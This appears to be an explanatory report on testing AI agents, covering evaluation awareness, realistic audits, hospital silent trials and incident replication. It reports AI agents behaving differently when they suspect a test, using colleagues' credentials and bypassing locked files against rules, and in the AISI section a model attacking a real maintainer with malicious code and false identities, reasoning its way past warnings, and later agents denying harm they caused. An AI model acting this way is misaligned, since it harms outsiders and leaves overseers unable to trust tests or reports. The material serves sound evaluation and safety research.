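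EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The cars would have kept passing the laboratory test even if regulators had repeated it on every car every year.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. Their results raised the questions that led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen admitted to it in September 2015 and later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice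 Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter that it was adding evaluations to detect such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). A test that varies is harder to program for, but also harder to repeat exactly.

### Evaluation awareness

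AI developers have the same difficulty when a language model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Models can do this without being programmed to, because they learn from enormous amounts of text and tests often have recognisable features, such as an invented company with a bland name, a tidy task, or a password in the first file the model opens.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, which can distort the result in either direction. It may behave well because it expects someone to check its actions, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. On a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform or cheat by exploiting what it knows about the test.

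A model might be able to spot a test if asked but never consider whether it is being tested while it works. It might also consider this and carry on as before. The test result is misleading only if suspicion changes what the model does, and that change in behavior is also the hardest part to measure.

### How well models recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary chats and others were longer sessions in which an agent used tools. Twelve models read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the main purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model in the transcript. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

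Li and colleagues summarise each judge's performance with AUROC, the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The twelve judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

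The benchmark also shows that such a measurement can easily go wrong if the questions don't suit the judge. The best questions differ between models, and using one fixed set for all of them can lower a judge's AUROC by as much as 0.08. On some practical coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never classed the likely motive as testing, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually classed them as tests. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts.

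Another distortion comes from the real transcripts. Six models each judged coding conversations that all six had produced, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none. A researcher who compares tests of one model with real sessions from another may therefore partly be measuring differences in style. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and offer a statistical correction for when these aren't available.

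Asking the question may make a judge more suspicious. AUROC is unaffected if suspicion rises equally for tests and real use, but it may rise more for one than the other. Li and colleagues also assume that the judges answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. Their real transcripts come from public collections, which probably differ from the traffic any one company handles.

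Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. It deletes something it shouldn't in 5% of the tasks it takes for real, and never when it suspects a test. The developers would see a deletion in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of tests, but the rate in real use would be 0.8 × 5% = 4%.

If the model improved until it recognised 95% of tests and wrongly suspected only 5% of real tasks, the rate would be 0.25% in tests and 4.75% in real use, 19 times as high. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use. This example is a worst case, because a model that notices a test may not change its behaviour.

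### Making simulated work more realistic

Many safety tests of agents are simulations run by another model. In the widely used tool Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, then plays the user and invents the results of every command the tested model runs. If the tested model requests a list of files, the auditor makes one up. This takes little effort and does no harm, but the invented details can reveal to the tested model that it is in a simulation.

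Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two remedies. The first uses more computing time on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or command result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticises every draft and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the drafts in pairs until one is left, and the audit continues with that one.

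The second remedy is to test the model in a real deployment scaffold, the program that gives a coding agent its instructions, tools and reminders. Claude Code is one example. Ahlqvist and colleagues run the tested model inside the real program rather than an imitation and intercept its messages, so that only the user and the command results are simulated.

Researchers measured realism by showing the tested model pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asking which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picked the simulation. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

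| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With criticism and revision | Ordinary coding audit | With the real coding program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The first two columns of results come from 149 scenarios and the last two from 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which are rewordings of the other 12. Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the last column are statistically significant. Combining a version of the first remedy with the real program gave the best results in the coding scenarios for every model tested, but GPT-5.5 still picked the simulation in only 9% of pairs.

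Some of the remaining difference comes from the scenarios themselves, since real users rarely give a coding agent a chance to sabotage a competitor. To separate this from the quality of the simulation, Ahlqvist and colleagues restarted 50 real Claude Code tasks from the user's first message and compared each simulation with the original session. With either remedy alone, the two Claude models still picked the simulation as the real session in fewer than 20% of pairs, so they could usually recognize the invented environment even on everyday tasks.

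More realistic tests also changed what the models did. In the ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated bluntly. When the same kind of harm was part of routine work for a believable employer, it often went along, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator without being asked, in scenarios with flagrant wrongdoing and no human to turn to. The realistic audits rarely set up such a situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead. The ordinary audits had therefore made Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was, and may have made GPT-5.5 look more dangerous.

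Making a test conversation more natural tends to make it drift away from what the test was supposed to examine. For GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used similar computing time for longer ordinary audits, they found more bad behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. They prefer the longer audits for finding as many problems as possible in current models, which rarely seem to exploit their awareness of a test. If a developer fears that a model does exploit it, they prefer the realistic audits.

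Under this method, the tested model helps design its own test, so it could in principle steer the audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of that but didn't investigate it. They use models for all the scoring and compared only one score with human judgement, the one for whether a model mentions a test. Anthropic, whose models are among those tested, supplied most of the computing power and employs one of the senior authors.

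### Continuing real sessions

An auditor that starts from a real session has less to invent. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor model continue it. The tested model received the genuine first part as its own history. The auditor then played the user and supplied command results for up to three more exchanges, steering towards one of three situations:

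- The user asks only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.
- The agent's credential stops working, and a colleague's credential is in a nearby file.
- The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked.

With three tested models, this made 900 audits. To measure realism, Lim and Neo had a judge model compare each of 90 audits, based on ten of the sessions, with 30 other real sessions. The judge picked the continued session as more realistic in 42% of comparisons and the original session in 43%, a difference well within the range of chance. When the auditor built the same three situations from scratch, the judge picked its version in 29% of comparisons.

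These percentages can't be compared with those from Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used the tested model as the judge. Lim and Neo used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap and fast model, for both the auditing and the judging. A stronger model might detect what it missed. Ten sessions is a small sample, and most of the variation in realism was between sessions. The tested models had to continue work that a Claude model had begun, and Lim and Neo didn't check whether the tested models detected the change of author.

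Within these limits, the audits give a useful picture of ordinary overreach. The tested models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, much as the invented booking agent did. They changed files when they had only been asked a question in 6 to 31 of 100, and Kimi K3 did so most often. They bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100.

A locked file can look like a mistake that a helpful agent should fix, so Lim and Neo repeated those audits with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint but concluded that it needed to "work around it".

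The low figure for the colleague's credential needs more caution, because some agents never ran a command that would have shown it to them. Those audits count as good behaviour even though the agent had no opportunity to misuse the credential. In proof-test terms, they have no coverage for this failure. An evaluator should report how many agents found the credential as well as how many used it.

### When a model doesn't mention a test

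The tested model did not say it was being evaluated in any of the 900 audits, but in five it was unsure. The scan also flagged one of the 100 unaltered real sessions. The models' silence in the other audits is weak evidence that they believed the work was real.

The results for GPT-5.5 show why. It hardly ever mentioned being tested in Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary audits, yet when they asked it to compare transcripts, it rated the real one as more realistic 99 times in 100. The low rate of mentions may be partly because some of its transcripts contained no readable reasoning, so a suspicion could have gone unrecorded. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of cases, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it.

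Both groups of researchers therefore treat the suspicion a model voices unprompted as a lower limit on its awareness of being tested, and its answer to a direct question as a rough upper limit. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own, provided it answers honestly. But the direct question may overstate awareness, because a model that recognises a test when asked may never think about it while fixing a bug. For GPT-5.5, the two limits are almost never and almost always, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to release it.

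A model's silence about being tested is more informative when comparing two versions of a scenario. If a model that usually writes out its reasoning often mentions a test in one version but does so much less in a more realistic one, the second version is probably less obviously a test. However, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests less often after the criticism and revision and still picked out the simulation in 93% of pairs. If developers train a model in a way that discourages such remarks, its silence is no longer informative even in a comparison.

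A change in behaviour is better evidence. An evaluator can run the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test and compare what the model does. If it deletes data in 1% of runs with the sign and 4% of runs without it, the sign affects its behaviour, whatever the model writes about it. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings have also found patterns associated with awareness of a test and suppressed them. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. Outside evaluators usually can't do this with commercial models because the companies don't give them that access.

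Developers can also rebuild a real incident as a test, which at least guarantees that the situation was once real.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals can test AI on real cases, without simulation, by running a silent trial. The hospital connects a model to its live data, and the model makes a prediction for each patient as the data arrive. The software stores each prediction without showing it to the doctors and nurses, who treat the patient as usual. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

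Testing a medical model on live patient data exposes it to problems that a tidy collection of old records often hides. A laboratory result may arrive after the model needs it, or a new scanner may save its images in another format. The patients may also be older or sicker than those in the training data. The model's output isn't used in care during the test, so its mistakes don't affect anyone's treatment.

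Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto reported such a trial in *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022). Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC, the measure Li and colleagues also use, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers found that the infants' ages, the ratio of left to right obstructed kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. If the hospital had relied on the first result, doctors would have received useless predictions from a model with an excellent test score.

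Before a silent trial begins, somebody has to decide whether to tell the doctors if the model flags a serious condition they seem to have missed. Never telling them would raise ethical questions. The researchers also need a reliable way to establish the right answer for each patient. If doctors order a scan only for patients they suspect have the condition, nobody will learn whether the model was right about the others.

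### When predictions change decisions

The main limitation of a silent trial is that it can't show what people would do with the predictions, because nobody sees them.

Clinicians may trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% correctly, and the most experienced 46%. A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's output, would have counted the wrong suggestions but not the errors they led radiologists to make. Clinicians can also ignore a good model. A silent trial could show that a ward would get 30 alerts a day, but not whether the nurses would still read them after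 a month.

A useful prediction also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. In a silent trial with 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate. The model would have raised an alert for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so it detects 80% of the cases and 40% of its alerts are correct.

The hospital then switches the alerts on, and early treatment prevents half of the 80 cases. Sixty patients still deteriorate, 40 of them after an alert. The model now seems to find only 67% of cases and to be right in only 20% of its alerts. Its measured accuracy has fallen because the 40 prevented cases no longer count as correct alerts. The silent trial measures accuracy better, but only a comparison with patients treated without the alerts, ideally chosen at random, can show the benefit.

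Agents are harder to test silently because each action depends on the result of the one before. The company with the clinic bookings could let its agent read real requests and propose an appointment for each, while a clerk makes the actual bookings. Comparing the agent's proposals with the clerk's bookings would reveal many mistakes. But if the agent proposes a database command that nobody runs, it gets no result and no refusal, and the trial ends before the agent has a chance to look for another credential. The company could invent a result, but that would turn the trial back into a simulation.

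People who deal with an agent may also change their behaviour once its decisions take effect. In a silent trial of the online shop's refund agent, human staff still decide the claims, so the trial can't show whether false claims would become more common once the agent paid them. To find out, the shop has to let the agent pay real refunds, beginning with a few small ones under a daily limit.

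## When a realistic test can itself cause harm

The refund trial is safe because the shop can cap its losses. Many realistic tests have no such cap. Engineers learn most when conditions match real use and no safeguard interrupts the test early. But real conditions may include the hazard, and each safeguard engineers switch off removes a layer of protection.

Suppose an AI agent tries something harmful in one run out of 100, and a filter misses 1% of such attempts. Over 122 runs, the chance that at least one attempt goes ahead is 71% with the filter off and 1.2% with it on. The filter's log would record the blocked attempts, but not what the agent would have done next or whether it would have succeeded. To find that out, testers have to switch the filter off, which makes harm in any single run 100 times as likely unless they add another safeguard.

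### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee rehearsed a countdown in their Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, Florida. NASA wanted to check that the spacecraft could run on its own power after disconnecting from the ground supply. To match launch day, technicians sealed the hatch and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure.

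Materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in such an atmosphere, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon and Velcro. That evening a fire broke out, probably because of an electrical fault. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and all three men died.

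The rocket under the spacecraft held no fuel, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, and no fire or medical crews were standing by at the pad. NASA had also used pure oxygen on the ground in its two earlier crewed programmes without a fire, which made the practice look proven.

The engineers could probably have checked the power supply with ordinary air in the cabin. But NASA made the launch conditions safer rather than making later rehearsals less realistic. It filled the cabin on the pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, replaced much of the flammable material, and fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds.

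### Chernobyl

The test at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was meant to improve safety. If reactor 4 lost outside power, the emergency diesel generators would need about a minute to take over. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply was shut off could power the cooling pumps in the meantime.

The test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, which they did on 25 April 1986. They also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. Then the regional grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift.

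As the operators reduced the reactor's power, it fell almost to zero. They withdrew most of the control rods to bring it back up, but reached only 200 megawatts. The plan called for at least 700, but they started the test anyway. Less than a minute later, they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core, and the power surged. The reactor exploded within seconds. Two workers died that night, and 28 plant staff and emergency workers died of radiation sickness within months.

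In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers concluded that disabling the cooling system had not affected the outcome, although people often blame the disabled protections for the accident. The advisers also put more weight on the reactor's design than the first international review had. The most dangerous condition, low power with few rods in the core, was not in the plan, so whoever approved the plan had not approved the test that took place. A rule to abandon the test if the power left the planned range would have prevented this accident, provided the operators obeyed it.

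The planners at Chernobyl regarded the test as an electrical one and hardly involved nuclear safety specialists. They judged the danger by the equipment they were studying and overlooked the reactor around it. NASA's planners made a similar mistake by overlooking the oxygen around the equipment they were studying.

### The AISI tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models.

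AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, but nothing prevented them from contacting strangers.

In ten runs, agents took actions outside the scope of the task that affected real people or organisations:

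| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent deceptive messages to other people and tried to plant instructions for other AI tools. The maintainer refused the code, and another member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The agent's session ended when its time ran out, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

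On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was fast, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its general monitoring picked up the traffic only because it looked unusual. An agent that kept to ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

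The table gives only a rough idea of how the models compare. One agent left public messages and working accounts behind, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. Even if they had been, finding no such actions in 44 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### The misconfigured tasks

The tasks were partly to blame. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods. But the tasks can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

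The agents also had no instructions to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, which AISI had not thought necessary for models trained to behave well. Security companies give human testers more guidance. Before testers attack a client's network, the companies agree on the targets, the systems to leave alone and the conditions for stopping, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes.

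### Would the agent have stopped if it had known?

During the tests, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was only a misunderstanding, clearer information should have stopped it from targeting them. AISI's researchers replayed the incident to test this.

When an agent's history becomes too long, its software replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the moment the model was about to submit the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. In some replays the model continued its task, with a simulator producing the results of its commands,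 and in others the researchers asked it about the situation.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

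The prohibition was thus far more effective than the facts, but it failed in 12% of replays, and with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An engineer could not claim that the instruction reduces risk even tenfold.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad reasons for thinking he wasn't. For example, the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI. Many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

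Anthropic ran its own replays and published them on the same day. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, but in only 13% when the researchers first edited its notes to warn that its actions could hurt real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers showed it that the people were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

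A warning worked well in one set of results and not at all in the other, probably because of timing. AISI's replays started when the model already had a plan and was about to carry it out, which is closer to Anthropic's later stage. Anthropic's explanation is that the model builds momentum as its own progress notes convince it that its approach is valid. If so, testers should state the limits at the start of a run and not count on correcting the agent halfway through.

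All these experiments share a weakness. The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that recognized the simulation would have had good reason to ignore the added statements. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected a simulation too often.

### The case for open access

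An attacker who obtains a powerful model will have internet access and will try to remove the filters. If AISI tested models only in a closed network with their filters on, it might understate a model's danger, and a government or company could rely on that result. Testing Mythos 5 without filters also reflects how some organisations use it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the invited organisations that use the model for defensive security get it without the filters built into Fable 5, its generally available sibling.

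Open access also exposed something AISI had not anticipated. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The maintainer's refusal and the model's reaction to it depended on his being a real person, so a sealed test might have recorded only a few refused connections.

The people the agents contacted hadn't agreed to take part in the test. Hospitals can't try a new drug on passers-by just because the results would be informative, and these people had even less chance to protect themselves because they didn't know a test was going on. The usefulness of the finding is also a weak justification for the risk, because AISI learned about the agents' treatment of strangers by accident while measuring their skill at security challenges, and needed controlled replays afterwards to make sense of it.

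The access may also have been broader than its purpose required. AISI says it let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, and it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The best case for open access therefore applies only to tests whose questions can't be answered with a restricted connection, which is a narrower set than the tests AISI ran. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

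### What each safeguard costs in realism

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised its test designs, and was resuming most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes and the other obvious remedies differ in how much they detract from a test.

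| Safeguard | Realism lost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow network permissions | Little if the agent only needs tools, much if the test concerns live websites | A permitted site also gives access to strangers |
| Simulated targets | Often a lot, because models notice | A simulated name or address turns out to be real |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | None until it intervenes | The first harmful action gets through |
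| Tasks with a legitimate solution | Little, though real attackers do meet dead ends | The agent goes out of scope anyway |
| A fresh risk judgement for each model | None | The judgement is wrong |

Network permissions need to distinguish between actions as well as between sites. On GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, an agent can find tools it may need but can also reach people it shouldn't contact. If AISI had only put GitHub on a list of allowed addresses, Mythos 5 could still have submitted its code. It is better to use a gateway that fetches approved files for the agent but refuses to create accounts, post messages or submit anything. An agent may take these refusals as a sign that it is being tested, but many real companies restrict their networks in similar ways.

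Somebody also has to check that the restriction works. Anthropic found four incidents in tests where Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This made it more excusable for Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Simulated targets protect outsiders most reliably, but a model that recognises the simulation may act differently than it would with real people. In later work at AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 fully simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack an outsider to solve its challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But GPT-6 Astra also wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so these runs don't show how often it would attack a real person. Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of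 runs. They also suspected that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, which may explain part of the improvement.

Even the name of a simulated target needs care. When an outside company tested an OpenAI model, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Internet standards reserve the ending ".example" so that nobody can register a name that uses it, but a capable model will recognise the ending. Testers can avoid both problems by registering a plausible name themselves.

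Live monitoring suits slow attacks such as the one on the software project, which took many steps. A monitor that flagged the malicious submission could have stopped the run before the agent used false identities to press the maintainer. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But a monitor must not rely on the agent's account of its own actions. In a different incident, Järviniemi and colleagues note, an Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. It is safer to judge the agent's commands without considering its explanations, as Claude Code's classifier does.

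Making every task solvable would remove one cause of bad behaviour, but it would also stop testers from learning how agents behave when they get stuck, as they often do in ordinary jobs. Testers can still give an agent an impossible task on purpose if they do it in a sealed network. In July, an error in the prompt made some solvable tasks look impossible, and the agents had access to the whole internet while they looked for another way.

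Reassessing the risk of open access for each model takes only time. AISI had considered that risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and concedes that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough. It had a recent reason to do so, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post reporting that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

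Testers can base the judgement on evidence by first giving each new model a short trial in a sealed network, where any attempt to contact an outsider fails but appears in the log. If a model goes out of scope as often as Mythos 5 did, in 9 of 43 runs, ten trial runs have a 90% chance of catching it at least once, assuming that the runs are independent and the model behaves the same way when sealed in. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one in 35, the chance is only 25%. A model with ten clean runs could still go out of scope as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so it shouldn't get an unrestricted connection on that evidence alone.

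## AI incidents traced step by step

When an agent causes harm, the first accounts usually name a cause but rarely show that the harm would not have happened without it. If an agent deletes a database, the cause may be a careless model, an overly powerful credential, or a task that leads straight to the deletion, and each needs a different repair. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test such explanations by experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident in a closed environment, along with a matched control that lacks only the reported cause. Agents work in both versions, and the researchers compare how often each ends in harm.

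### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr. This happened during a freeze on code changes, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

In the replication, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search in a demonstration app, and the agent's instructions declare a code freeze. Programmers normally run a project's automatic tests after a repair. Here the tests delete and recreate a table in the database that the live site also uses, so running them wipes 1,206 live records. A file in the project states that the database is shared, but the agent has to read it and work out the consequence. The matched control has the same task and instructions, but its tests use a temporary database and do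 no harm.

The measure is a subtraction:

effect of the cause = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

Agents built on five models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, an effect of about 50 percentage points. On their own, 15 sessions without harm are consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. But a script written to act as recklessly as possible also did no harm in the control, so a hidden second cause is unlikely.

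Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, where both models asked for permission because of the freeze. Even so, the shared database can lead some current models to delete the records. The experiment can't show what happened inside Replit, because the researchers had none of its logs and didn't use the original agent's model.

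### What 108 replications showed

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the incidents they could verify, 199 were suitable for replication. AI agents built 108 replications of 96 of them, for about $3.28 each.

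The agents that build replications can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents under test, so a model from a different company reviewed each build. An ordinary program then checked the files, records and payments at the end of each session to determine whether harm had occurred. The tested agents' own accounts would have been unreliable, as Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

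The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the reported cause was present, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Since nearly everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the reported causes make harm more likely in these simulations.

Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but this figure combines the main runs with later ones. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. Later runs added another 39. In 23 of these, older or weaker models caused the harm in an unchanged replication, so the five current models no longer seem to make those mistakes. The other 16 reproduced the harm only after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the public report had left out. In the main runs, only 32 replications showed a difference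 between incident and control that was too large to attribute to chance.

Harm usually depended much more on the situation than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. Newer models may still cause harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, while the other five models' rates on the same replications ranged from 15% to 35%.

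### Harm without an attacker

Seventy-two of the suitable incidents caused real-world harm. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. In the 62, an agent doing its assigned task overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site or a payment in the wrong unit. Data loss was the most common result, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents.

Security researchers' demonstrations show nearly the opposite pattern. Of the 89 in the catalogue, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections. Part of this difference probably comes from how incidents become public. Researchers have to play the attacker to demonstrate a weakness, while a company that is attacked may keep quiet or never notice. The figures show that ordinary mistakes cause much of the known harm, but they are weak evidence that real attacks are rare.

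Replications without an attacker also led to harm more often than replications of prompt injection for all five models, though the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was small (29% against 28%). Malicious or altered tools led to harm more often than either, in 49% to 73% of sessions. An agent that installs such a tool at its user's request has little reason to suspect it.

Agents often failed to recognise a danger they had already read about. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the result of an earlier command had shown the hazard. No agent in the 164 sessions identified the hazard as a danger before acting.

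### Which defences worked

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with a defence taken from the original report or the supplier's later fix. For some of these, they wrote an adapted version to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defence | How it works | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves only actions the task asked for | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
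| Data-flow tracking | A program follows where data came from and restricts where it can go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Checks on tools | Lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Instructions and labels | Rules in the prompt, marks around untrusted text, a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |

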